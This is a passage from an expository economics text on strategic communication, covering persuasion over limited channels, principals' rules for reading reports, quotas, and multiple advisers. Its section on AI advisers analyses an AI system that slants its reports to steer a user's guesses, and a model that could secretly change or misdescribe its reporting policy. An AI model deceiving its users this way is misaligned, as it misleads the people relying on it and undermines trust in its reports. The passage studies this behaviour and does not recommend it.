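In their example, a firm presents a large number of projects to a board of investors. Each project is good or bad with equal odds, independently of the others. An approved project earns the investors 1 if it is good and costs them 7 if it is bad, and a rejected one earns nothing. The firm wants as many approvals as possible. Investors approve only if a project is good with probability at least 7/8, since 7/8 × 1 then balances 1/8 × 7. (At exactly 7/8 they are indifferent, but the firm can tip them over at negligible cost.)

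With an unrestricted channel, the firm recommends every good project and one in seven bad projects. It recommends 1/2 + 1/14 = 4/7 of all projects, and 7/8 of those are good, so the investors approve every recommended project.

Suppose the board has time for only one yes-or-no message for every two projects. If the firm reports on half the projects and ignores the rest, it wins approval for 2/7 of all projects. It can raise this share to 1/3 by pairing the projects and sending one message per pair. It always recommends a pair if both projects are good, recommends it with probability 1/6 if only one is good, and never recommends it if both are bad. The firm then recommends a third of all pairs. In a recommended pair, both projects are good with probability 6/8, and each is the only good one with probability 1/8. Each project is therefore good with probability 7/8, so the investors approve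 both.

Larger batches do better still, up to a limit that Le Treust and Tomala's theorem identifies. Let c be the channel's capacity per project, in bits. The agent's average payoff can never exceed the best value of

Σ λₘ u(νₘ)

over all spreads in which posterior νₘ occurs with probability λₘ, the posteriors average to the prior μ, and

H(μ) − Σ λₘ H(νₘ) ≤ c

Here u(ν) is the agent's payoff when the principal holds belief ν, and H is entropy. The left side of the inequality is the mutual information between the state and the message. So the problem is the same as before, except that the agent may use only spreads that convey at most c bits per project. With a large enough batch, the agent can get as close to this value as it likes.

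The upper bound follows from the data-processing inequality, since the investors cannot learn more about the projects than came through the channel. Le Treust and Tomala reduce the batch to a single project by picking one at random and treating the batch's average payoff as the expected payoff on that project. Showing that the firm can approach the bound is harder. Shannon's codes deliver nearly all the intended recommendations without error, but they were designed for a receiver that takes decoded messages at face value, while the investors form their beliefs from everything they receive. Le Treust and Tomala prove that in a large batch these beliefs are close to the intended ones for nearly every project.

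With half a message per project, c is 0.5. The firm's best spread puts the investors at 7/8 with probability λ and at some low belief p otherwise, and the two constraints determine both numbers:

1/2 = (7/8)λ + p(1 − λ)

1/2 = λH(7/8) + (1 − λ)H(p)

The solution is λ ≈ 0.519 and p ≈ 0.095. The firm therefore loses only about 9% of its approvals when the number of messages is halved, provided it links enough projects together.

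Noise makes batching even more valuable. Suppose the firm can send one yes-or-no message per project, but one message in four arrives reversed. If the firm treats each project separately, no message can raise the investors' belief above 3/4, and they approve nothing.

| Channel | Capacity per project, in bits | Approvals, one project at a time | Approvals, very large batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clean message per project | 1 | 0.571 | 0.571 |
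| One clean message per two projects | 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.519 |
| One message per project, a quarter reversed | 0.19 | 0 | 0.298 |

The unrestricted policy uses 0.69 bits per project, so capacity beyond that doesn't help the firm. Below 0.69 bits, extra capacity has what Le Treust and Tomala call a shadow price. When the firm has 0.19 bits per project, another hundredth of a bit raises approvals by about 1.1 percentage points. At 0.5 bits, it raises them by about 0.4 points. The calculation closely resembles one by Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013), who reduce the agent's payoff directly for each reduction in uncertainty and find that the concave closure still gives the answer. In Le Treust and Tomala's model, the shadow price comes from the channel's limited capacity.

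Noise can improve cheap talk, as in the pigeon and mediator examples, because it blurs reports that the agent can't credibly blur on its own. An agent that commits to a policy can build any randomness into it, so adding noise to the channel never raises the agent's best payoff.

### Bits without value

The investors gain nothing from these messages. Whenever they approve a project, it is good with probability 7/8, so they break even on average. They would do just as well by rejecting every project without reading the messages. Under the unrestricted policy, they receive 0.69 of the 1 bit they would need to know a project's quality for certain, but their average payoff is still zero, whereas certainty would earn them 0.5 per project.

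The problem is which 0.69 bits the investors get. If the firm instead recommended six good projects in seven and no bad ones, it would convey the same number of bits, but the investors would earn 3/7 per project, or 86% of what full knowledge would bring. The number of bits is the same because recommending one bad project in seven, as the firm does, reduces mutual information as much as passing over one good project in seven.

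A narrow channel can also turn a helpful agent into a useless one. Le Treust and Tomala add a second investment, which earns 1 in the bad state and loses 7 in the good one, and let the firm collect its fee on either. With a clean channel, the firm reveals the state, and the investors pick the right investment every time and earn 1, so the conflict of interest costs them nothing. If noise reverses a quarter of the messages, the firm can convey only 0.19 bits per decision, and it uses them to get the investors to invest as often as possible. It makes them 7/8 certain of the state in 41% of cases and tells them nothing in the rest. They invest 41% of the time and earn nothing on average. A loyal agent with the same channel could have revealed the state outright in 19% of cases, earning them 0.19 per decision.

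### A ceiling on what the principal gains

The judge and the investors gained nothing. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study the most a principal can gain when the agent has a simple, extreme bias. In their model, a user must guess a string of n bits and scores one point for each bit guessed correctly. An AI system sees the string and wants the user to guess 1 as often as possible, whatever the true bits are. It commits to the reporting policy that is best for itself, breaking ties in the user's favor.

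Let R₀ be the user's expected score with no report. Yachbes and Tardos prove that the report can raise it to at most (n + R₀)/2, halfway from R₀ to the perfect score of n. Blind guessing already gets half the bits right on average, so the report can multiply the expected score by at most 3/2.

The proof has two parts. First, give each bit one point if the guess is correct and one point if the guess is 1. The total is at most 1 when the true bit is 0 and at most 2 when it is 1. Summing over all n bits, the expected number of correct guesses plus the expected number of 1-guesses cannot exceed n plus the expected number of 1s in the string. So the more 1-guesses the agent secures, the lower the upper limit on the expected number of correct guesses.

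Second, the agent can always get the user to guess 1 often by drawing a second string at random from the prior and showing the user both strings without saying which is real. Each is equally likely to be real, so wherever either string has a 1, the user has no reason to prefer 0 and guesses 1. If a bit is 1 with probability p, the user guesses 1 for it with probability 2p − p². No policy can exceed 2p (or 1, if that is smaller), because the user guesses 1 only when it is at least as likely as 0. This policy always gets at least halfway from p to that maximum. At p = 0.4, for instance, it achieves 0.64, where the maximum is 0.8 and halfway is 0.6. The agent's best policy does at least as well, so by the sum from the first part, the user makes at most (n + R₀)/2 correct guesses.

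If the bits are independent, the user gains nothing, because the agent can treat each bit as a separate defendant and use the prosecutor's policy on it. For example, if a bit is 1 with probability 0.3, the agent recommends 1 whenever the bit is 1, and with probability 3/7 when it is 0. If the bits are nearly independent, meaning that every string is at least 1 − η times as likely as it would be with independent bits, the user gains at most ηn points. With 100 bits and η = 0.05, that is at most five extra correct guesses.

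Correlations between bits can force the agent to reveal some that it would rather hide. Yachbes and Tardos construct a prior over six strings of six bits. The user guesses 3.1 bits correctly on average without a report and 3.9 under the agent's best policy, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. Two of the strings are 100101 and 100110. When the agent presents these as equally likely, the user guesses 1 for both of the last two bits, as the agent wishes. But the first four bits are the same in both strings, so the user learns all four, including two 0s that the agent would rather hide.

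The true maximum lies between 39/31 and 3/2. No single prior reaches 3/2, because that would require every bit to be a fair coin flip. In that case the agent says nothing, and the user might as well guess 1 throughout and gains nothing. The word "guarantees" in the paper's title could mislead, because the theorem gives an upper bound on the user's gain. The only guaranteed minimum is R₀, which the user can still score by ignoring the report. The upper bound depends on an agent that, unlike the warehouse adviser, does not care about the truth.

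### Hidden biases and a principal with its own information

The warehouse board knew its adviser's bias, but in *On the Role of Side Information In Strategic Communication* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016), the committed agent's bias varies from case to case and is hidden from the principal. The state X and the bias θ are both normally distributed. The principal's loss is the squared difference between its estimate and X, and the agent's loss is the squared difference between that estimate and X + θ.

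The agent's best policy is to report X + αθ, where X is the truth and θ is the agent's bias. If X and θ are independent with variance 1, α is about 0.62. The agent includes only part of its bias because the principal responds more to a less biased report. If the agent reported X + θ, the estimate it wants, the principal would move its estimate by only half a unit for each unit change in the report. Under the best policy, the principal's expected squared error drops from 1 without a report to 0.28, compared with 0.5 if the agent reported X + θ and 0 if it reported X.

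When capacity is limited, the agent still computes the same blend, X + 0.62θ, and compresses it with an ordinary code. With one bit per state, the principal's error is 0.46 with the biased agent and 0.25 with a loyal one. With three bits, the errors are 0.29 and 0.016. Each additional bit divides the error by four with a loyal agent, but with the biased agent the error never falls below 0.28. If the noise in the channel also follows a bell curve and the agent's transmission power is limited, the agent does not need large batches. It is optimal to scale the blend to the available power and send it one number at a time.

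A principal often knows something about the state already. Le Treust and Tomala (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Side Information at the Decoder*, show that the channel's capacity then limits only what the message adds to that knowledge, measured as the mutual information between state and message given what the principal already knows. This lets the agent shape beliefs more freely with the same channel, but the principal's own information also makes the principal more inclined to take some actions that the agent dislikes.

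*Information-Theoretic Limits of Strategic Communication* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2018) gives an example in which the second effect outweighs the first. Two states are equally likely. The agent always wants the principal to take action 2, but the principal does so only if it is more than 60% confident of state 2. When the principal has no information of its own, the agent's best policy gets it to take action 2 up to 83% of the time. In the other case, the principal has a test that comes out positive 90% of the time in state 2 and 30% of the time in state 1. If it relied on the test alone, it would take action 2 in 60% of cases, and the agent's best policy raises this to only 64%. The principal would earn just as much by following the test and ignoring the agent, so its entire gain comes from the test.

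Akyol and colleagues prove that, in the bell-curve model with no limit on transmission power, letting the agent see the principal's test result before reporting changes nothing for either side.

### Can an AI system commit?

All of these results require the agent to fix its policy before it sees the state, and the principal to know that policy. Kamenica and Gentzkow explicitly assume that the agent cannot distort or conceal the result once it is known. A law that requires prosecutors to disclose their results can achieve this. Researchers disagree about whether anything comparable binds an AI system.

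Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) assume in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that the agent commits to a reporting policy. In their model of competing AI providers, each developer commits to a rule for continuing any conversation, which they compare to fixing the weights of one version of a language model and deploying it. The user knows all the rules and responds as well as possible. Hasani Balyani and colleagues instead model AI advice as cheap talk. They argue that an AI adviser speaks after seeing the relevant input and cannot bind itself to a policy that an outsider has verified.

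Part of the disagreement is over who the agent is. Collina and colleagues mostly have the developer in mind, who makes its choices during training, before any user has asked anything. Hasani Balyani and colleagues are thinking of the model, which has the facts in front of it when it answers. (Collina and colleagues add that the developers in their model could themselves be AI systems that train other AI systems.)

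Fixed weights are a weaker constraint than commitment in the theory's sense. The prosecutor's policy works because it obliges him to report exonerating results that he would rather suppress. A model with frozen weights can still follow the rule "look at the case, then say whatever will get the best reaction". Users who knew this would discount everything it said, as in cheap talk. A developer who foresaw their reaction would train a rule that sometimes gives unwelcome answers and so earns trust. Persuasion is therefore the better description if training rewards a model for how users respond to its overall reliability, while cheap talk is closer if training rewards each answer for exploiting the trust that users already have.

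The user must also know the policy, and someone who cannot test the model can learn little about its policy from the weights. Suppose the firm in the investment example secretly doubled the share of bad projects that it recommends, from 1/7 to 2/7. Its approval rate would rise from 57% to 64%, and investors who had been breaking even would lose 0.5 per project. To tell the two policies apart with a 5% chance of error either way, they would need to check what the firm had recommended on roughly 85 projects that turned out to be bad. A company that runs one version of a model on thousands of similar cases and later learns the outcomes can do this, so commitment is a fair approximation of its situation. Cheap talk better describes the situation of someone who asks a chatbot a single question, because they cannot make this check. Even for the company, a new version or a changed system prompt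 makes the old record less useful.

*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) tries to do without advance commitment by having a persuading language model describe, during the conversation, how its messages depend on the facts (its information structure). This tells the listener what the policy is supposed to be, but the description is itself an unverified report. A model that gains by misdescribing its policy has the same incentive to do so as to misreport anything else.

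How the agent's ability to commit affects the principal depends on how their goals conflict. If the firm cannot commit, the investors reject everything, and if it can, they break even, so they earn nothing either way and only the firm benefits. The warehouse board, by contrast, benefits a great deal from commitment. Commitment can also hurt the principal. In the opening section's game with a safe action, an agent that could commit would stay silent, and the principal would get 8 instead of the 10 it earns in the cheap-talk equilibrium where the agent reveals the state.

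## When the principal commits to a rule for reading reports

The principal can also be the one that commits, as the warehouse board did when it promised to add 1.1 million to whatever figure the adviser named. The principal announces how it will respond to every possible report, and the agent chooses its reports knowing the rule.

Vora and Kulkarni ask how many states such a principal can recover exactly. In their model, the agent sees a sequence of n symbols, each from a list of q possible ones, and reports a sequence of the same length, which the principal's rule decodes into a sequence. The agent's payoff depends only on the true and decoded sequences, and is the average of its payoffs on the individual symbols. The principal wants to decode as many sequences as possible correctly. When several reports suit the agent equally well, Vora and Kulkarni assume that it sends the worst one for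 the principal, so the principal can recover at least as many sequences as they calculate.

### Learning more by accepting fewer reports

Their smallest example has three possible states and a single report. The agent earns 0 whenever the principal decodes the truth, and otherwise gains or loses as follows:

| True state | Principal decodes 0 | Principal decodes 1 | Principal decodes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
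| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

If the principal believes every report, the agent reports 1 when the state is 0, because that gives it a utility of 1. In state 1 it is indifferent between reporting 1 and reporting 2, and in state 2 it tells the truth. In the worst case the agent reports 2 in state 1, and the principal recovers only state 2.

The principal does better by announcing that it will decode a report of 1 as 2. An agent in state 0 can then make the principal decode only 0 or 2, and it prefers 0, so it no longer tells the lie that kept the principal from recovering state 0. The principal now recovers states 0 and 2, and gives up only state 1, which it could not count on recovering anyway.

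The principal needs to commit to the rule only if state 1 is more likely than state 2. The agent now reports 2 in both of these states. If state 2 is more likely, the principal would guess 2 even without a promise. If state 1 is more likely, a principal without a commitment would guess 1, and an agent in state 0 that expected this would also report 2. The principal can then recover state 0 only by committing to guess 2 after a report of 2, even though it knows that guess is probably wrong.

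### The sender graph

Vora and Kulkarni use a sender graph to find the best rule in general. Each state is a point, and a line joins two states if the agent would lose nothing by passing one off as the other. In the example, lines join 0 to 1 and 1 to 2, but not 0 to 2. An independent set is a set of points with no lines between them, and the largest one here is {0, 2}.

The maximum number of states the principal can recover is the size of the largest independent set. To see why it cannot recover more, suppose a rule recovers two states x and y, and the agent loses nothing if the principal decodes y when the truth is x. Some report leads the principal to decode y, and the agent can also send that report in state x. In the worst case it will, so the principal does not recover x, which contradicts the assumption.

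To recover that many, the principal picks a largest independent set, accepts any report inside it as true, and decodes every other report as some fixed member of the set. The decoded state is therefore always in the set. If the true state is also in the set, the agent strictly prefers the truth to every other member, so it reports honestly. Vora and Kulkarni's version declares an error after a report outside the set and assumes that the agent would do anything to avoid one. This threat isn't necessary, since allowing the agent to report only states in the set has the same effect.

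Suppose the board in the warehouse case sets whatever budget it decodes. The adviser then gains by naming the next figure up, but not by naming the one after that, which would overshoot the budget the adviser wants by 5 million. Lines therefore join 4 to 8, 8 to 12 and 12 to 16, and the board can recover two of the four figures, such as 4 and 12. The board could recover all four under the "plus 1.1" rule because that rule changed the budget attached to each report, which Vora and Kulkarni's principal cannot do.

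For a batch of n reports, the points of the graph are whole sequences, and a line joins two sequences if the agent loses nothing on average by passing one off as the other. Let αₙ be the size of the largest independent set. The information extraction capacity is its growth factor per report:

Ξ = lim αₙ^(1/n) as n → ∞

A capacity of 2 means that each additional report roughly doubles the number of sequences the principal can recover, or log₂ 2 = 1 bit per report. The capacity is at most q and at least α₁, since the principal can always treat the reports separately.

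Reading reports in batches can raise the number of states the principal recovers per report, even in very symmetrical cases. Suppose five states, numbered 0 to 4, form a ring. The agent does not mind if the principal mistakes a state for one of its neighbors, but it dislikes any other mistake. The principal can recover two states from one report, so it can recover four pairs from two reports read separately. If it reads the two reports together, it can recover five pairs: 00, 12, 24, 31 and 43. The capacity is √5, or about 2.24, states per report.

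The same ring appears in a problem Shannon posed in 1956 about how many messages can cross a noisy channel with no chance of error. There, a line joins two signals if noise could make them look alike. Vora and Kulkarni show that for every such channel there is an agent with the same capacity, who doesn't mind the confusions the noise can cause but dislikes all others. Their capacity therefore includes Shannon's zero-error capacity as a special case and is just as hard to compute in general.

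Over a noisy channel, the limit is the smaller of the agent's capacity and the channel's zero-error capacity, because the principal has to pair sequences that the agent will report honestly with signals that noise cannot confuse. The three-state agent above has a capacity of 2, so a channel that carries three symbols perfectly is no better than one that carries two. Noise never helps in this setting, though it sometimes does in cheap talk. Requiring certainty can also sharply reduce how much a channel can carry. Shannon's line that gets 1 digit in 100 wrong carries 0.919 bits per digit by the ordinary measure, but its zero-error capacity is zero because any sequence of digits could turn into any other.

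### Quotas and chains of lies

Three equally likely states hold log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, and the principal in the example gets 1 bit from a single report. Whether batches can close the gap depends on how much the agent's lies cost it. Vora and Kulkarni compare the agent above with a second one, which faces the same temptations but loses more from some of the other lies:

| True state | Principal decodes 0 | Principal decodes 1 | Principal decodes 2 |
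|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 1 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2.5 | −1 | 0 |

For a single report, both agents have the same sender graph, and the principal recovers two states from either. With two reports, their graphs differ. Suppose the truth is 01 and the agent gets the principal to decode 10. Either agent gains 1 on the first symbol. On the second symbol, the first agent loses 1 and breaks even overall, so the principal cannot recover both 01 and 10. The second agent loses 2.5 on that symbol, so it would rather tell the truth.

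The principal can commit to a quota, which fixes how often each symbol may appear in a batch. Suppose it accepts only batches in which 0, 1 and 2 appear equally often. An agent that reports a 0 as a 1 then has one 1 too many, so it must report some true 1 as something else, and so on until the numbers balance. Any misreport that swaps one acceptable batch for another therefore breaks down into closed chains of lies. In the chain 0 → 1 → 2 → 0, for instance, the agent reports a 0 as a 1, a 1 as a 2 and a 2 as a 0. If every closed chain leaves the agent worse off overall, it reports every acceptable batch honestly.

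| Chain of lies | First agent's total | Second agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 → 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 1 → 2 → 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 → 2 → 0 | −3 | −4 |
| 0 → 1 → 2 → 0 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 0 → 2 → 1 → 0 | −3 | −5 |

The second agent loses on every chain, so the principal recovers every batch that meets the quota. The number of such batches grows by a factor that approaches 3 per report, which is the full 1.58 bits. The approach is slow:

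| Reports in the batch | Batches that meet the quota | Growth factor per report | Share of all possible batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1.82 | 22% |
| 6 | 90 | 2.12 | 12% |
| 30 | 5.55 trillion | 2.66 | 2.7% |
| 300 | about 4 × 10¹⁴⁰ | 2.94 | 0.3% |

With three reports, the quota recovers fewer sequences than a rule that accepts any sequence of 0s and 2s, which recovers eight. With six reports, the quota recovers 90 sequences and the other rule recovers 64.

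The first agent's capacity stays at 2 however long the batch is, because swapping a 0 and a 1 leaves the agent no worse off. If two different batches have their 2s in the same places, then wherever they differ, one has a 0 and the other a 1. The agent's gains from reporting the first batch as the second and the second as the first sum to zero, so at least one of these lies leaves it no worse off. The principal can therefore recover at most one batch for each arrangement of the 2s, and n places allow only 2ⁿ arrangements.

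Both arguments extend to any number of states. The capacity is at least the size of the largest set of states within which every closed chain of lies gives the agent a net loss. It is at most the Shannon capacity of the graph that joins two states if the agent's gains from the two lies between them add up to zero or more. When the two bounds agree, as they do for both agents here, they give the exact capacity.

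In a result Vora and Kulkarni call quite surprising, an agent has the largest possible capacity even though the principal learns nothing from a single report. The agent has three states, and it gains 1 from any lie that understates the state and loses 4 from any lie that overstates it. For every pair of states, the agent gains by reporting the higher one as the lower, so the principal can recover only one state from a single report, which is no information. But a chain of lies has to return to the state where it started, so it must include at least one overstatement. Even the best such chain gains 1 twice and loses 4 once, for a net loss of 2. The agent's capacity is therefore 3, the maximum for three states.

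Similarly, suppose the warehouse adviser reports on many sites and must use each of the four figures equally often. The adviser wants every budget to be 3 million higher, but the quota fixes the total, so the adviser can only move money between sites. Swapping the figures for a 4 million site and an 8 million site leaves the first budget 1 million above what the adviser wants and the second 7 million below. The squared misses add up to 50, compared with 18 if the adviser reports truthfully.

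The size of the bias makes no difference here. The adviser's average squared miss is

average of (a − θ)² − 2b × (average a − average θ) + b²

where a is the budget, θ the right figure and b the bias. The quota fixes the average budget, so the last two terms are constant. What remains is the board's own average squared miss, and the adviser wants to minimize it just as the board does. An adviser who wanted 300 million more for every site would fill in the same form in the same way.

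This depends on the squared losses, under which a large shortfall on one site hurts more than a small gain on another helps. If the adviser's loss were instead the size of each miss, and the adviser wanted at least 12 million extra for every site, a million more on one site would offset a million less on another. The adviser would then be equally happy with every way of filling in the form, and the capacity would fall from 4 to 1, meaning the principal would learn nothing from the report.

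Le Treust and Tomala allow any payoffs and any noisy channel, and their solution for a committed principal also includes a quota. The principal decides how often each decoded symbol appears and how it acts on each one. The agent then matches states to symbols as it likes, within the limits set by those frequencies and the channel's capacity. Under this formula, a warehouse board that handles very large batches does as well with the biased adviser as it would with a loyal one. Over a clean channel, its average squared miss approaches zero, compared with 1.21 under the "plus 1.1" rule.

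### Allowing a few errors

The last column of the batch table shows a weakness of exact recovery. As batches get longer, the principal can recover more of them, but the recoverable ones make up a shrinking share of all possible batches. If the three states are equally likely, a batch of 300 has a 0.3% chance of meeting the quota exactly.

Vora and Kulkarni (2023), in *Achievable Rates for Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender*, prove that if the agent has even one lie that leaves it no worse off than the truth, then under any rule the worst-case chance that the principal gets some part of a long batch wrong never falls to zero. They therefore allow a small share of the symbols in a batch to be wrong, and ask when the chance of exceeding that share vanishes as batches grow, however small the share is.

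With two states, the answer is a single inequality. Suppose a repair company inspects machine parts and tells their owner which are faulty. The company gains 1 whenever the owner mistakes a sound part for a faulty one and pays for a repair. It loses 2 whenever the owner mistakes a faulty part for a sound one, because the part later breaks under warranty. If the owner asks about one part at a time, the company calls every part faulty, and the owner learns nothing. But if the company must call a fixed share of each batch faulty, it has to pass a faulty part as sound for each needless repair, for a net loss of 1.

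The owner can get nearly everything right in large batches exactly when this exchange loses the company money. If a missed fault cost the company 1 or less, the worst-case chance of failure would approach 100% under every rule. With more than two states, the condition is that every closed chain of lies loses the company money. Vora and Kulkarni prove that this is enough, and that no rule works if some chain makes it money. They leave open the case in which the best chain breaks even.

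A rule can also fail by accepting too much. In one of their examples, restated here with machine parts, 30% of the parts are faulty, and the owner tolerates up to two mistakes in each batch of ten. If the owner insists that exactly three parts be called faulty, 92% of batches stay within that limit. If the owner instead accepts any number from three to six, since the number of faults varies, an honest company would keep 97% of batches within the limit. But this company calls extra parts faulty to reach six whenever it can, and the share falls to 35%.

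When faults are rarer, there is a firm upper limit on how many different reports the owner can use. If 10% of the parts are faulty, a long batch contains 0.47 bits of information per part, and a yes-or-no answer about each part could carry 1 bit. But if the owner accepts enough different reports to carry more than 0.72 bits per part, some of them must call over 20% of the parts faulty. In a batch of 100, the company would prefer such a report to the truth even if it missed all ten real faults, because the missed faults would cost the company 20 and the needless repairs would earn it more than 20. With a loyal sender, spare capacity never does harm, and the receiver can use it to reduce errors.

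### Linking decisions

Economists studied quotas before information theorists did. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) prove a general theorem for groups of people with private preferences. In one of their examples, two people vote between options a and b. Each may prefer either option weakly or strongly, with all four cases equally likely. When they disagree, they would like to follow the stronger preference. But in a single vote, both would claim to feel strongly, so they can only count votes and toss a coin to break a tie.

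Suppose they have many such decisions to make, and each person must claim each of the four preferences on a quarter of them. Claiming a strong preference on one decision uses up a claim they could have made on another, so both people save these claims for the decisions that matter most to them. The seller who could credibly say which of two products suited the buyer better faced a similar limit, since only one of the two could be called better.

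The theorem covers any target rule that is efficient, meaning that no other rule would make someone better off on average without making someone else worse off. Efficiency rules out gains from shuffling claims among the decisions, as the condition that chains of lies lose does. If a person could gain from such a shuffle, the designer could have written it into the rule. The others would see the same mix of claims and be no worse off, so the original rule would not have been efficient. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that as the number of decisions grows, everyone's average payoff approaches what the target rule would give them, in every equilibrium and without payments.

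Jackson and Sonnenschein assume that what one person wants does not depend on what the others know. That assumption fails for a principal who needs facts from an agent. They note that a nearly truthful equilibrium still exists in such cases, but that there may be others that are far from truthful. Vora and Kulkarni's results fit the principal's problem better, because they cover every best reply the agent might choose.

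Even an agent willing to report honestly has to lie sometimes under a quota, because real batches rarely match it. In a batch of 100 parts with a 10% fault rate, the number of faults differs from ten by about 2.4 on average, and the company must misreport that many parts. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the share of forced lies shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of decisions, so in a batch of 10,000 parts, about 0.24% are still misreported on average. The loss can shrink faster in some cases. For bargaining between a buyer and a seller, *A note on linked bargaining* describes a mechanism that allows a slightly richer set of claims and makes the loss shrink exponentially.

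The agent may also tell more lies than the quota requires. Suppose the right figures for four warehouses are 4, 4, 8 and 12, but the agent must use each of 4, 8, 12 and 16 once. It could meet the quota with one lie by reporting one of the 4s as 16. With squared losses, it prefers three smaller lies and reports 4, 8, 12 and 16 in that order. The quota doesn't prevent this because the lies don't form a closed chain. Jackson and Sonnenschein had defined near-truthfulness as telling as few lies as possible, but their proof ruled out only closed chains. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected the definition to allow more lies. The theorem still holds because the share of lies approaches zero as batches grow.

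Quotas can also work over time. The agent starts with a budget for each possible report, and once it has used up one budget it cannot send that report again. In an early example from 1982, Townsend showed that two parties can share risk almost efficiently if one of them may claim a bad year only a limited number of times. But the agent has to be patient. The repair company gains 1 today from a needless repair and loses 2 when it later runs out of "faulty" reports and has to pass a broken part. If it discounts the future at 1% a month, the company gains by lying whenever the loss is more than 69 months away. Jackson and Sonnenschein conclude that patience, in effect, limits how many decisions one can link.

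An agent may also want to withdraw from the scheme. One of Jackson and Sonnenschein's sellers has 500 objects to trade and must claim a low value for a fifth of them. If by chance she values all of them highly, she would do better to stay out. The designer can let her withdraw from the whole batch once she sees the outcome, and in large batches she will almost never want to. Letting her withdraw from individual trades can ruin the scheme, because she could lie about some objects and then back out of the trades that turned out badly.

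### Where quotas fail

The principal has to know what the agent wants, and a small mistake about this can be expensive. Suppose the owner believes that a missed fault costs the repair company 2, but a loophole in the warranty makes the true cost 0.8. In a batch of 100 parts with ten faults, the company gains by calling ten sound parts faulty and passing all ten faulty ones. It earns 10 from the unnecessary repairs, loses 8 on the missed faults, and still meets the quota. The owner pays for ten useless repairs and runs ten broken machines.

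The agent's goals must also be the same for every item in the batch. Suppose the warehouse adviser wants 6 million extra for sites run by friends and nothing extra for the rest. The average may still be 3 million extra per site. A friend's site needs 4 million and another site needs 8 million. If the adviser reports truthfully, the friend's site gets 6 million less than the adviser wants and the other gets the amount the adviser wants, so the squared misses add up to 36. If the adviser swaps the two figures, the misses are 2 and 4 million, and their squares add up to only 20. A quota removes the adviser's reason to inflate the total, but the adviser can still gain by favoring one site over another.

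Third, the principal must know how often each state occurs. If the quota is 10% and the true fault rate is 15%, the company misses a third of the faults, and larger batches do not help. The owner cannot discover the mistake from the reports, because they always show 10%. The principal in effect gives up learning the overall frequency of each state to learn the state of each item.

Independence matters for the same reason. Suppose half of all batches come from a good supplier with a 5% fault rate and half from a bad one with a 15% fault rate. The average is 10%, but almost no large batch comes close to it. If the owner offered two forms, one with a quota of 5% and one with 15%, the company would always choose the second. The owner needs another source, such as a spot check of a few parts, to find out which supplier a batch came from.

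A quota can be the best rule even when the principal doesn't know how informative the agent's evidence will be. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) shows this for a principal that commits to a decision rule and wants to limit its worst-case regret. This standard is cautious, so a principal with good reason to expect informative evidence might do better with another rule.

Finally, the principal must be willing to reject reports that are probably true. If batches of 100 parts average ten faults, about one batch in eight will have 14 or more by chance. In such a batch, the company can truthfully say that it has found too many faults for the form, and the owner would like to repair them all. But if the owner accepts this claim, the company will make it every time. The owner therefore has to leave at least four parts broken in such a batch to be able to trust the other reports.

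The owner hardly needs to commit to acting on reports that meet the quota. In a large batch nearly every entry is true, so the owner would want to act on the report anyway. Even an owner who had promised nothing could use a quota if both sides treated every claim above it as uninformative. The promise matters most when missing an item would be a disaster. An owner of aircraft engines could hardly refuse to look at an eleventh fault, and a company that knew this would not take the quota seriously.

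## Asking several agents with different interests

A principal that cannot commit to a rule or collect reports in batches may still be able to ask a second agent. Suppose two advisers have studied the warehouse site and both know the right budget, which can again be anywhere from 0 to 20 million dollars. The first wants 3 million more than the right figure and the second wants 5 million more. If asked alone, the first adviser could credibly say only whether the figure is above or below 4 million, and the second could say nothing useful.

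The board can instead have the two advisers report privately and at the same time, then set the budget at the lower of the two figures. If the other adviser tells the truth, reporting a higher figure changes nothing, and reporting a lower one moves the budget further from what the adviser wants. Neither gains by lying, so the board learns the exact figure. This works however large the two advisers' upward biases are.

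### Two advisers and one number

The arrangement is fragile because such advisers can meet beforehand and agree to exaggerate, as Battaglini (1999) points out in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*. If both add 3 million, the first gets exactly the budget it wants. The second can't raise the budget further on its own, so neither has a reason to break the agreement.

Honest mistakes also make it harder to get the truth from two advisers. Suppose each adviser has a tiny chance of misreading the site and seeing a random figure. When the two reports differ, either could be wrong, so the board's best guess is halfway between them. An adviser who adds 6 million to the truth then raises the budget by 3 million. Battaglini proves that when the state is a single number, no equilibrium in which both agents report the truth survives a small chance of such mistakes.

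The principal learns less if the second adviser hears the first one's report before speaking. For example, the first might name a figure 3 million too high, and the second, who wants even more, repeats it. Krishna and Morgan (2001) prove in *A Model of Expertise* that no equilibrium reveals everything when two advisers speak in turn. Consulting the second adviser never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. With opposite biases, allowing a rebuttal can lead the advisers to reveal everything.

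Opposed advisers who report at the same time can also reveal everything, but only if the board holds strange beliefs when their reports conflict. Suppose one adviser wants 3 million more than the right budget and reports 12, while the other wants 3 million less and reports 10. If the truth is 10, the first adviser has lied and would gain from any budget between 10 and 16. If the truth is 12, the second has lied and would gain from any budget between 6 and 12. A budget of 20 would leave either liar worse off than telling the truth. Battaglini shows that the board can always find such a punishment if the two biases add up to no more than half the range of possible budgets, which is 10 million here. But the board will set 20 only if it believes, after hearing 10 and 12, that the right figure is 20. Battaglini does not find these equilibria plausible either.

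### Asking each agent where it has no stake

The principal can do much better when it has two things to decide. Suppose the board must set a construction budget and a staffing budget. If one adviser wants extra money only for construction and the other only for staff, the board can ask the first about staffing and the second about construction, because each agrees with the board on the item it is asked about.

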